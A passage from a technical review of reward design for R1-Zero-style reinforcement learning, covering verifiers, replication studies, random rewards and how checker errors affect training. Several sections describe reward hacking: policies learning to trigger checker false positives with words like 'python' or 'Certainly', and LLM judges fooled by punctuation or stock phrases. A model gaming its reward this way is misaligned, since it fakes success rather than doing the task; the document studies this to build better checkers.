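Guo and colleagues accept some neural scorers. In the supplement, they name two robust ways to reduce reward hacking: rule-based rewards, and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. They say these language models work particularly well for short, definite answers and poorly for long pieces of writing. Their objection to neural rewards for reasoning therefore applies most strongly to models that judge a response without a reference answer, although the *Nature* article rules out outcome and process models without making this distinction.

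DeepSeek's known use of a verifier on reasoning tasks, to select fine-tuning data for R1, was also less risky than reinforcement learning. Selection puts much less pressure on a scorer than thousands of updates do. If a scorer picks the best of *n* responses, the resulting choices differ from the policy's usual output by a KL divergence of

**log n − (n − 1)/n**

Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses shifts the output distribution away from the policy's by a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats. The policy writes all 16 before any are scored, so it can't learn to write responses that the scorer overrates. This may also be why DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking responses but not for reinforcement learning.

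Calling such verifiers robust seems too generous, given what happened to Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar weakness in language models acting as judges, including large general-purpose ones. They sometimes accepted a response that contained no answer, only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase about solving the problem step by step. A reference answer narrows the judge's task, but the judge is still a neural network that reads text written by the policy.

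Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a neural verifier in large-scale reinforcement learning at about the same time as DeepSeek released R1. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), describes a reward model for mathematics that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Moonshot preferred it to a reward model that gave a score directly because it was more accurate in spot checks. The trained model was competitive with the leading reasoning models of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a neural reward must ruin a large training run. But this doesn't show that the reward model worked better than a good rule-based checker, and R1-Zero reached a similar level with rules alone.

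Moonshot also tried to stop the policy from guessing the right answer, a kind of hacking that even a perfect checker or verifier cannot prevent. It excluded multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and proofs, and removed other questions if a model could guess the answer within a few attempts without reasoning. DeepSeek kept multiple-choice science questions in its reasoning data.

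## What replications found about each reward

DeepSeek published no experiment that changed only one part of R1-Zero's reward. Other groups tried this in 2025 and 2026 on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most used Alibaba's Qwen models, which greatly affected the results. Some Qwen models improved even when the reward had nothing to do with the right answer.

### Penalising answers without a box

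*SimpleRL-Zoo* applied R1-Zero's recipe to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using GRPO and about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH. The usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format reward. The researchers also tried a stricter reward, which gave −1 to any response that didn't put its final answer in a box.

The penalty eventually made training collapse for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta. The model's responses quickly grew longer, but its accuracy didn't improve. The penalty also hurt Qwen2.5-7B, even though that model already followed the format at the start. Later in training, its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

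The format penalty may hurt a weak model because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose two of eight responses are correct but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and four are wrong and unboxed. With the penalty, the two wrong boxed answers score 0 and the other six score −1, so the wrong boxed answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answers get −0.58. Without the penalty, the correct answers would get +1.73.

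DeepSeek's format reward was probably milder. DeepSeek didn't publish the reward's scale, but one possibility comes from *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), which modelled its format reward on R1-Zero's and set it to 1 or 0. On that scale, a correct response without tags scores the same as a wrong response with them, rather than lower. DeepSeek's format reward also applied to the tags around the reasoning, not a box around the answer. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a good reason to avoid strict penalties with weak base models, but it is poor evidence that the format reward hindered R1-Zero.

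### Training with no format reward

A strong base model may not need a format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It used PPO instead of GRPO, dropped the KL penalty, and used a template much like R1-Zero's. The models adopted the required format early in training without a format reward.

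The set-up made the format easy to learn. The template ended with an opening think tag, so the policy only had to close it. The checker also looked for the answer between the answer tags. A correct answer outside them received no accuracy reward, so in effect that reward also reinforced the format.

DeepSeek had trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with its own recipe, so the results can be compared directly:

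| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

The two models' scores differ by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is too little to rank them, although Hu and colleagues describe their results as superior. They also emphasise that they needed only about a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 16 times as many responses. They trained for 1,200 steps with 8,192 responses each, or about 9.8 million responses if the batch size stayed the same throughout. DeepSeek's run had just over 10,000 steps with 512 responses each, or a little more than 5 million. On that assumption, Hu and colleagues used almost twice as many responses as DeepSeek.

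The comparison can't isolate the effect of the format reward because the algorithm, the KL penalty and the training questions also differed. But it shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can reach this performance without a format reward. Hu and colleagues also claim that such a minimal reward prevents reward hacking. They mention preliminary experiments in which complicated rewards seemed easier to exploit. However, even a simple reward depends on a checker that can make mistakes.

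### Rewarding format alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed the accuracy reward instead. In their format-only runs, a response earned 1 if it presented its answer, right or wrong, in the usual form for a mathematical solution, and 0 otherwise. They checked the form with SymPy.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding only format worked about as well as rewarding correct answers for the first 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run barely improved through step 100, while the run with the accuracy reward pulled ahead.

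The table gives average scores on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier American competition. The last column is the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Accuracy reward | Format reward only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
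| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly activates abilities the model already has. Their results fit this conclusion, but some of the starting scores were artificially low. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen's own template, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same model with no template. Format-only training reached 72.6%, so most of its gain on this benchmark only regained accuracy lost to the template. On the AMC, the model scored 45.8% without a template and 55.4% after format-only training, which looks more like real progress.

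DeepSeek-Math-7B's starting score was even more misleading. Xin and colleagues measured 1.0% on MATH-500, whereas *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports 19.4% for the same base model. Training with the accuracy reward raised the score to only 22.4%. It isn't surprising that a format reward could match this, since the model hardly learned any mathematics with either reward.

A much smaller test had the opposite result. It used the chat model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 100 questions from GSM8K, and rewarded the model only for putting its answer in tags. Tag use rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

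Part of the explanation is probably that the experiments measured accuracy differently. Xin and colleagues extracted the answer from the response, so a model that solved a problem but presented the solution badly could score higher by improving only its format. In the small test, the program took the last number in the response as the answer, with or without tags, so learning to use tags couldn't by itself raise the score.

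The format rules also differed. Xin and colleagues required a valid mathematical answer, while the small test required only the tags. A policy can satisfy the tag rule by writing any number between the tags, with no working. The smaller model also had less mathematical ability to rely on once training no longer rewarded correct answers. Nobody has varied these factors separately, and the small test was a single run, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

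By step 20 of the small test, tag use had already reached 97% and accuracy had fallen to 6%. Little changed after that, probably because a format reward that every response earns cancels out within the group. This could also explain why Xin and colleagues' format-only runs levelled off.

The small test also combined accuracy and format rewards, as R1-Zero did. With 70% of the reward for accuracy and 30% for format, tag use rose from 39.0% to 83.8% and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model reached nearly the same accuracy, 33.5%, but almost stopped using the tags. A format reward therefore seems useful for keeping a format that the accuracy reward doesn't require.

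### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that replaced the accuracy reward with a random number. Random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors.

A random reward doesn't favour any kind of response on average, so it shouldn't teach the policy anything about mathematics. If it raises benchmark scores almost as much as a correct reward does, a higher score is weak evidence that the accuracy reward taught the model to reason.

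But Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions were in the model's pretraining data. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it reconstructed the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

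*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiments on three models. Random rewards, and rewards for wrong answers, clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. They did little for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and eventually harmed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two Qwen models are closely related, so memorised questions alone don't easily explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the template, which lowered the base model's starting score and left more to recover, whereas the instruction-tuned model had already been trained with it.

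Another explanation is GRPO's clipping. With a common clip ratio of 0.2, a token's probability can grow by 20% in an update before the objective stops rewarding further growth. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% can never reach it, since the limit would be 108%. Clipping can therefore hold back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so even random rewards may reinforce what the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

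This mechanism is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how varied its token choices are, without extracting useful information from the reward. The paper also argues that its training data doesn't overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math, but that wouldn't rule out the model having memorised the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third view, that stronger models are more likely to improve under random rewards, and notes that some non-Qwen models have improved too. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

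*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a follow-up, rules out some simple versions of the third view. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens in the next stage, called mid-training. The researchers gave both checkpoints the same stored responses and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The number of correct responses that happened to earn a reward was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. The difference must come from something in the model itself that changed after only about 0.1% more training data.

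These results are a reason for caution about any replication that uses Qwen and reports only older benchmarks. They cast less doubt on R1-Zero's main result, because R1-Zero did very well on an olympiad held after its base model's knowledge cutoff, while Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer competition. The clipping explanation also may not apply to R1-Zero. If its clipping was as loose as in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, it would have done much less to preserve the policy's existing behavior.

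### How much the base model matters

The ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* provide a better test of the ordinary accuracy reward because they come from several families and shared the same training settings. The table shows seven of them. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks, and the AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts.

| Base model | Average before | Average after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
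|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

Every model's average improved, so correct rewards work outside the Qwen family. But the three weakest models in the table made almost no progress on the AIME. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B started with nearly the same AIME score and ended 15 points apart, so a low starting score on hard problems doesn't mean a model can't learn to solve them.

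The difficulty of the questions also had to suit the model. As the questions got harder, Mistral-7B did worse and Qwen2.5-7B did better. On the hardest set, Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward and its training broke down. A developer who used the same questions for both models could easily conclude that the reward worked for only one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly. Reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B produced only a small gain, but it worked much better after they continued the model's pretraining on mathematical text. The architecture and size stayed the same, so this is good evidence that knowledge from pretraining limits what the reward can achieve.

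In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, three templates produced very different starting scores, but reinforcement learning brought all three versions to about 40% on average when the training questions were suitable. With R1-Zero's template, which fitted the model badly, the questions had to cover a wide range of mathematics. With Qwen's template, the model did best after training on GSM8K's simple word problems, which nearly doubled its score on harder tests. These problems were probably too easy to teach much new mathematics, so training must have mostly strengthened reasoning the model could already do.

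*SimpleRL-Zoo* has evidence that training can do more than make existing solutions more common. If that were the only effect, the base model should catch up with the trained one when both get enough attempts at each problem. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested this by measuring how often Mistral-Small-24B solved a problem at least once in several attempts. The trained model still had a clear lead on competition problems at 128 attempts, and the gap was between 13 and 30 points across the numbers of attempts tested. This contradicts the earlier result in *DeepSeekMath*, where the share of problems solved at least once didn't grow. The starting model may explain the difference, since DeepSeek had instruction-tuned its model before reinforcement learning.

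### Reflection, response length and fine-tuning

The base model also affects whether reflection seems to emerge during training. V3-Base already wrote some reflective phrases. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to identify reflective behaviour rather than relying only on particular words. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours from the start and changed little. Reinforcement learning can therefore make reflection much more common, but replications with these Qwen models are poorly suited to detecting the increase.

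*SimpleRL-Zoo* also suggests that GRPO's length bias wasn't the only reason responses grew longer. Its version of GRPO gives every token in a group the same weight, which removes the advantage of long wrong responses, but responses still grew longer in nine of the ten models. Longer responses weren't always better. Mistral-7B's often became incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* used PPO, but it is weaker evidence on this point because Liu and colleagues found that its code also divides by response length. They found the same in several other popular PPO programs, so switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

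These experiments give some support to DeepSeek's decision to skip supervised fine-tuning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. This improved the model's accuracy at first but lowered the accuracy it eventually reached, and 500 steps of fine-tuning did more harm than 100. Because the solutions were short, this result doesn't count against R1's cold-start data, which contained long reasoning.

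### DeepSeek's own smaller models

A related objection is that R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, may have already learned to reason from the output of other companies' models. Guo and colleagues say they didn't deliberately add synthetic text to its pretraining data, but that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that the data included a lot of written reasoning, which helped the base model produce solutions worth reinforcing.

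To test the objection, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first of the new reasoning models, a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B couldn't have learned from its output. After about 10,000 updates, the result was Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 22.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 4.6 |
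| GPT-4o | 9.3 | not reported |

The 2025 result is the more convincing one because the competition took place after the base model's release. It makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, and it shows a large gain on the kind of new test where random rewards had mostly failed. The experiment also answers the specific objection about o1 fairly well. (V3-Base's knowledge cutoff was in July 2024, so the objection was weak for R1-Zero in any case.)

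Guo and colleagues conclude that the model developed advanced reasoning strategies by itself, which is more than the scores show. They don't report how often the base model checked its work before training, or how this changed. They also compare the trained model with the instruction-tuned model rather than the untrained base. Even a model from before o1 could have learned to reason from textbooks, forum posts and the output of older language models.

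This success is hard to reconcile with another of DeepSeek's findings. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive, and the extra reasoning didn't make them more accurate. DeepSeek had substantial success only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using a sufficiently large and capable model.

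Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, so size can't be the whole explanation. It probably succeeded because its pretraining specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek doesn't name the two models that failed, so outsiders can't check this.

DeepSeek used the AIME as its main measure of progress, which may have made the failures look worse than they were. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, DeepSeek-Math-7B's average score more than doubled while its AIME score went from 0.0% to 0.6%, so training would have seemed to fail if judged by the AIME alone. DeepSeek's small models may have learned to solve easier problems too, although the repetition suggests that something had also gone wrong.

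Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with the R1-Zero recipe, scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. That is far above the 27.2% that *SimpleRL-Zoo* reached from the same base with about 8,000 questions and much shorter training. But learning from a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning at this size. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base on R1's responses, with no reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6%.

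### Testing the same changes at 671 billion parameters

Only a few of these findings come from R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base. Liu and colleagues tested it directly, which established how it responds to the template and that it shows early signs of reflection. It also answered many MATH questions correctly within eight attempts, although Qwen2.5 models did better. The accuracy reward therefore had correct answers to reinforce from the start.

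V3-Base could probably also do without a format reward. Qwen2.5-32B did, and learning a few tags shouldn't be harder for a more capable model. For the same reason, the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B under a format penalty is unlikely to predict how V3-Base would behave.

It is much harder to predict how V3-Base would respond to random rewards or to a format reward alone. The OLMo 2 experiment suggests that small differences in training data can change the outcome, and V3-Base differs from the tested models in data and size. Like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was trained on a lot of mathematics. But without a template, V3-Base behaved like an ordinary base model, whereas Qwen already answered questions.

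A short test would need little computing power compared with the original run. R1-Zero's training averaged about 9.7 GPU hours per step, so 100 steps would take about 970 GPU hours, or roughly $1,900 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Early steps probably took fewer GPU hours than the average because the responses were shorter. In the experiments on small models, the format-only runs leveled off within 100 steps. The main obstacle for outsiders would be training a model of this size at all, which takes hundreds of GPUs and software that DeepSeek hasn't released.

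## How rule-based checkers go wrong

The replications mostly assumed that the checker graded each answer correctly. DeepSeek's argument for rule-based rewards also relies on the checker's grades, which are a reliable reward only if they are rarely wrong or the policy can't exploit the mistakes. Researchers have since measured how often common checkers are wrong and how different mistakes affect training. Mathematics checkers make many mistakes, but mostly by rejecting correct answers, which does much less harm than accepting wrong ones.

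### Correct answers that checkers reject

A checker can reject a correct answer because of a single full stop. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, the independent researcher Esther Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break after a fraction, and ran four checkers on them. Any rejection of a rewritten answer was certainly a mistake, so nobody had to label the results. The audit used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers she had deliberately made wrong.

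| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage checker using SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

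The last two rows show the same Hugging Face library with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. A developer who changes one setting could change the reward considerably without noticing. Unlike the others, the SymPy checker never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers.

The text normaliser's high score slightly overstates its accuracy, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle. The score therefore excludes sets and unreduced fractions, and the normaliser rejected every rewritten answer of those two kinds. The normaliser also isn't R1-Zero's checker, which DeepSeek hasn't released.

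Units cause similar trouble. If the reference answer to the train question is 60 and a response ends with "60 km/h", whether it is marked correct depends on how the checker handles the unit. Math-Verify accepted all the answers with an added unit in one setting and half of them in the other. Deleting units isn't safe, because the checker would then also accept "60 metres per second".

These percentages don't measure how many correct answers a checker would reject during training, because models don't write all the variants equally often. On real responses, Huang and colleagues found that checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. *Checking the Checkers* cites a measurement on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Rule-based checkers did much worse on free-form science answers, recognising only 35% to 58% of the correct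 ones, so DeepSeek had a good reason to use multiple choice for science.

### Wrong answers that checkers accept

Xin also tested the checkers on answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three checkers rejected every such answer. The SymPy checker rejected them all when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, probably to cope with rounding, and 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly that proportion. Its false-positive rate on these answers averaged 16.0%, a figure that doesn't show the sudden change at 10,000.

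Other false positives depend on what the reward is supposed to measure. A lucky guess deserves its reward if the aim is only a correct final answer, but *Checking the Checkers* points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. By that stricter standard, a policy that guesses at random on four-option questions has a false-positive rate of 25%, even if the checker compares letters perfectly. Moonshot excluded such questions from Kimi k1.5's training for this reason.

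Code checkers usually go wrong because tests are missing. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to 80 times their original number, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. They also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. But extra tests can also reject correct programs. A later study of MBPP, a similar set, inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and found that only about half of them were wrong.

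### What random errors do to the reward

The simplest model of an unreliable checker assumes that its mistakes are random. It accepts a wrong response with probability ρ+, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability ρ−, the false-negative rate, regardless of what else the response contains. With rewards of 1 and 0:

**expected reward of a correct response = 1 − ρ−**

**expected reward of a wrong response = ρ+**

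**J = (1 − ρ−) − ρ+ = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−**

J is the expected difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct responses (ρ− = 0.14), as in Huang and colleagues' average, and accepts 2% of wrong ones (ρ+ = 0.02). A correct response then receives an average reward of 0.86 and a wrong one 0.02, so J, the difference between them, is 0.84.

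The value of 0.02 is only illustrative. Huang and colleagues found that over 99% of accepted answers were correct, but this doesn't determine the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose a checker accepts 86% of correct answers, and 99% of the answers it accepts are correct. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts about four of the 500 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 0.9%. If 900 are correct, it accepts about eight of the 100 wrong ones, a rate of 7.8%.

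GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which leaves the difference in reward between correct and wrong responses unchanged. If this were the only adjustment to the rewards, as in Dr. GRPO, random errors would on average reduce the learning signal to 84% of its strength for every question. Its direction would stay the same, and a higher learning rate could make up for much of the reduction.

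Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses:

**difference in advantage = J / √(m(1 − m)), where m = ρ+ + J × s**

Here *s* is the share of responses that are truly correct and *m* is the share that the checker accepts. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming a large group of responses.

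| Truly correct responses | Difference with a perfect checker | Difference with errors | Signal remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 3.48 | 76% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 2.00 | 86% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.69 | 85% |
| 75% | 2.31 | 1.76 | 76% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.18 | 47% |

The loss is largest when the policy almost always answers a question correctly. A perfect checker would give 0 only to the few wrong responses, but the checker in the example also gives 0 to 14% of the correct ones. When 95% of responses are correct, about 73% of the zeros go to correct responses, so a zero is poor evidence of a mistake.

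On very hard questions, where the policy has the most to learn, even a 2% false-positive rate can produce most of the rewards. If only 1% of responses are correct, a checker that accepts 86% of correct responses and 2% of incorrect ones accepts 0.86% of all responses correctly and 1.98% by mistake, so about 70% of the rewarded responses are wrong.

### Whether random errors lower the final accuracy

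Rad and colleagues argue that when J is positive, random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. In their model, the share of wrong responses eventually falls to zero in this case, provided the policy sometimes finds a correct answer. Nothing improves on average when J is 0, and wrong responses take over when J is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

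The delay can be long. In their model, the share of wrong responses late in training falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. For that share to fall to a hundredth of its value, training would have to last 10 times as long in the first case and 100 times as long in the second.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach a less comforting conclusion. They prove that random errors lower the final accuracy when training includes a fixed KL penalty, because a weaker reward signal can't push the policy as far from the reference model. They also trained small models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and randomly flipped rewards:

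| False-positive and false-negative rates | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

The condition in the second row is close to the example above and lowered the two models' scores by 3.2 and 5.6 points. But these runs didn't use clipping, and according to *Checking the Checkers*, restoring it in a short follow-up raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so part of the drop may come from the training settings.

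These results are compatible, because Rad and colleagues' main prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. R1-Zero's loose KL penalty did little to hold it near its starting point, so random errors probably slowed its training more than they lowered its final accuracy, although no one has tested this at R1-Zero's scale.

J alone doesn't predict whether training will succeed, even when errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although its J was higher, at 0.4. Qwen also makes surprising gains from random rewards, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from its tolerance of errors here.

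### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The SymPy checker's mistake with large numbers is systematic, meaning it happens every time an answer meets certain conditions. A policy can learn to produce systematic false positives because every response with the right feature earns the reward. This doesn't work for random false positives, since accepting a wrong response once doesn't make the checker more likely to accept it again.

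In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on problems whose true answers they always knew. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a close relative of GRPO. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four responses to each question. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table gives the percentage of new sums that the models solved on a single attempt.

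| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
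| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The models solved 20.6% and 16.2% before training, so the "python" rule left both worse than they started. The random errors did far less damage, even though they look much larger.

The two word rules had different effects because they changed the rest of the response differently. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and mostly continued to do the arithmetic. With "python", they learned to write code, followed by an invented output that was usually wrong. To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect checker. This is positive if those responses tend to be better than average. They then trained models with many different three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional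 advantage led to collapse, and ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

J doesn't capture this problem because it describes the checker at one moment. Suppose 5% of the wrong responses contain the trigger when training starts, and the checker makes no other mistakes. J is then 0.95. If the policy learns to use the trigger in every response, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0. The random-error model would predict that learning stops there, but it could not predict the collapse, because J can't be negative when a checker accepts every correct answer.

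A lower initial error rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. This is possibly because training pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, improved at arithmetic. This kind of recovery is possible only if the policy can find another way to write the answer. If the checker can't parse any correct answer to a question, the policy gets no useful signal from that question.

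The test most relevant to mathematics checkers used an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When the checker accepted answers within a relative error of 0.0001, the same tolerance as in Xin's SymPy checker, the model stopped improving early. With every looser tolerance, it collapsed. The effect on R1-Zero's questions would probably be smaller, because the sums in this test had decimal answers, which allow more near misses than the short whole numbers common in competitions. Still, a tolerance meant to prevent false negatives can become the main source of false positives.

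### Why the training record can't expose the problem

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a developer cannot, in general, notice these errors from the training data if the only information about correctness comes from the checker.

They divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume that the checker accepts every correct response. Let *p* be the share of all responses that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. The policy's true accuracy is then

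**accuracy = p(1 − q)**

Training raises *p*, but it can also raise *q*. If *p* goes from 0.6 to 0.8 while *q* goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the average reward rises by a third, but accuracy, *p*(1 − *q*), falls from 30% to 24%. In general, accuracy falls when *p* times the rate of change of *q* exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate of change of *p*.

To find out when *q* grows, they model training as a smooth, continuous process called gradient flow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to change to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. The ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows when

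**(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0**

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. For instance, correct responses might be tidier than rejected ones, and accepted errors tidier still. The second term is never negative and grows as accepted errors become more common, so the problem can reinforce itself, though a strongly negative first term can prevent this.

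In simple simulations, accuracy improved throughout when *q*, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, started at 10%. Accuracy rose and then fell when *q* started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%. For a mathematics checker whose acceptances are 99% correct, *q* starts at 1% on average, but it can be much higher on hard questions, where correct responses are rare.

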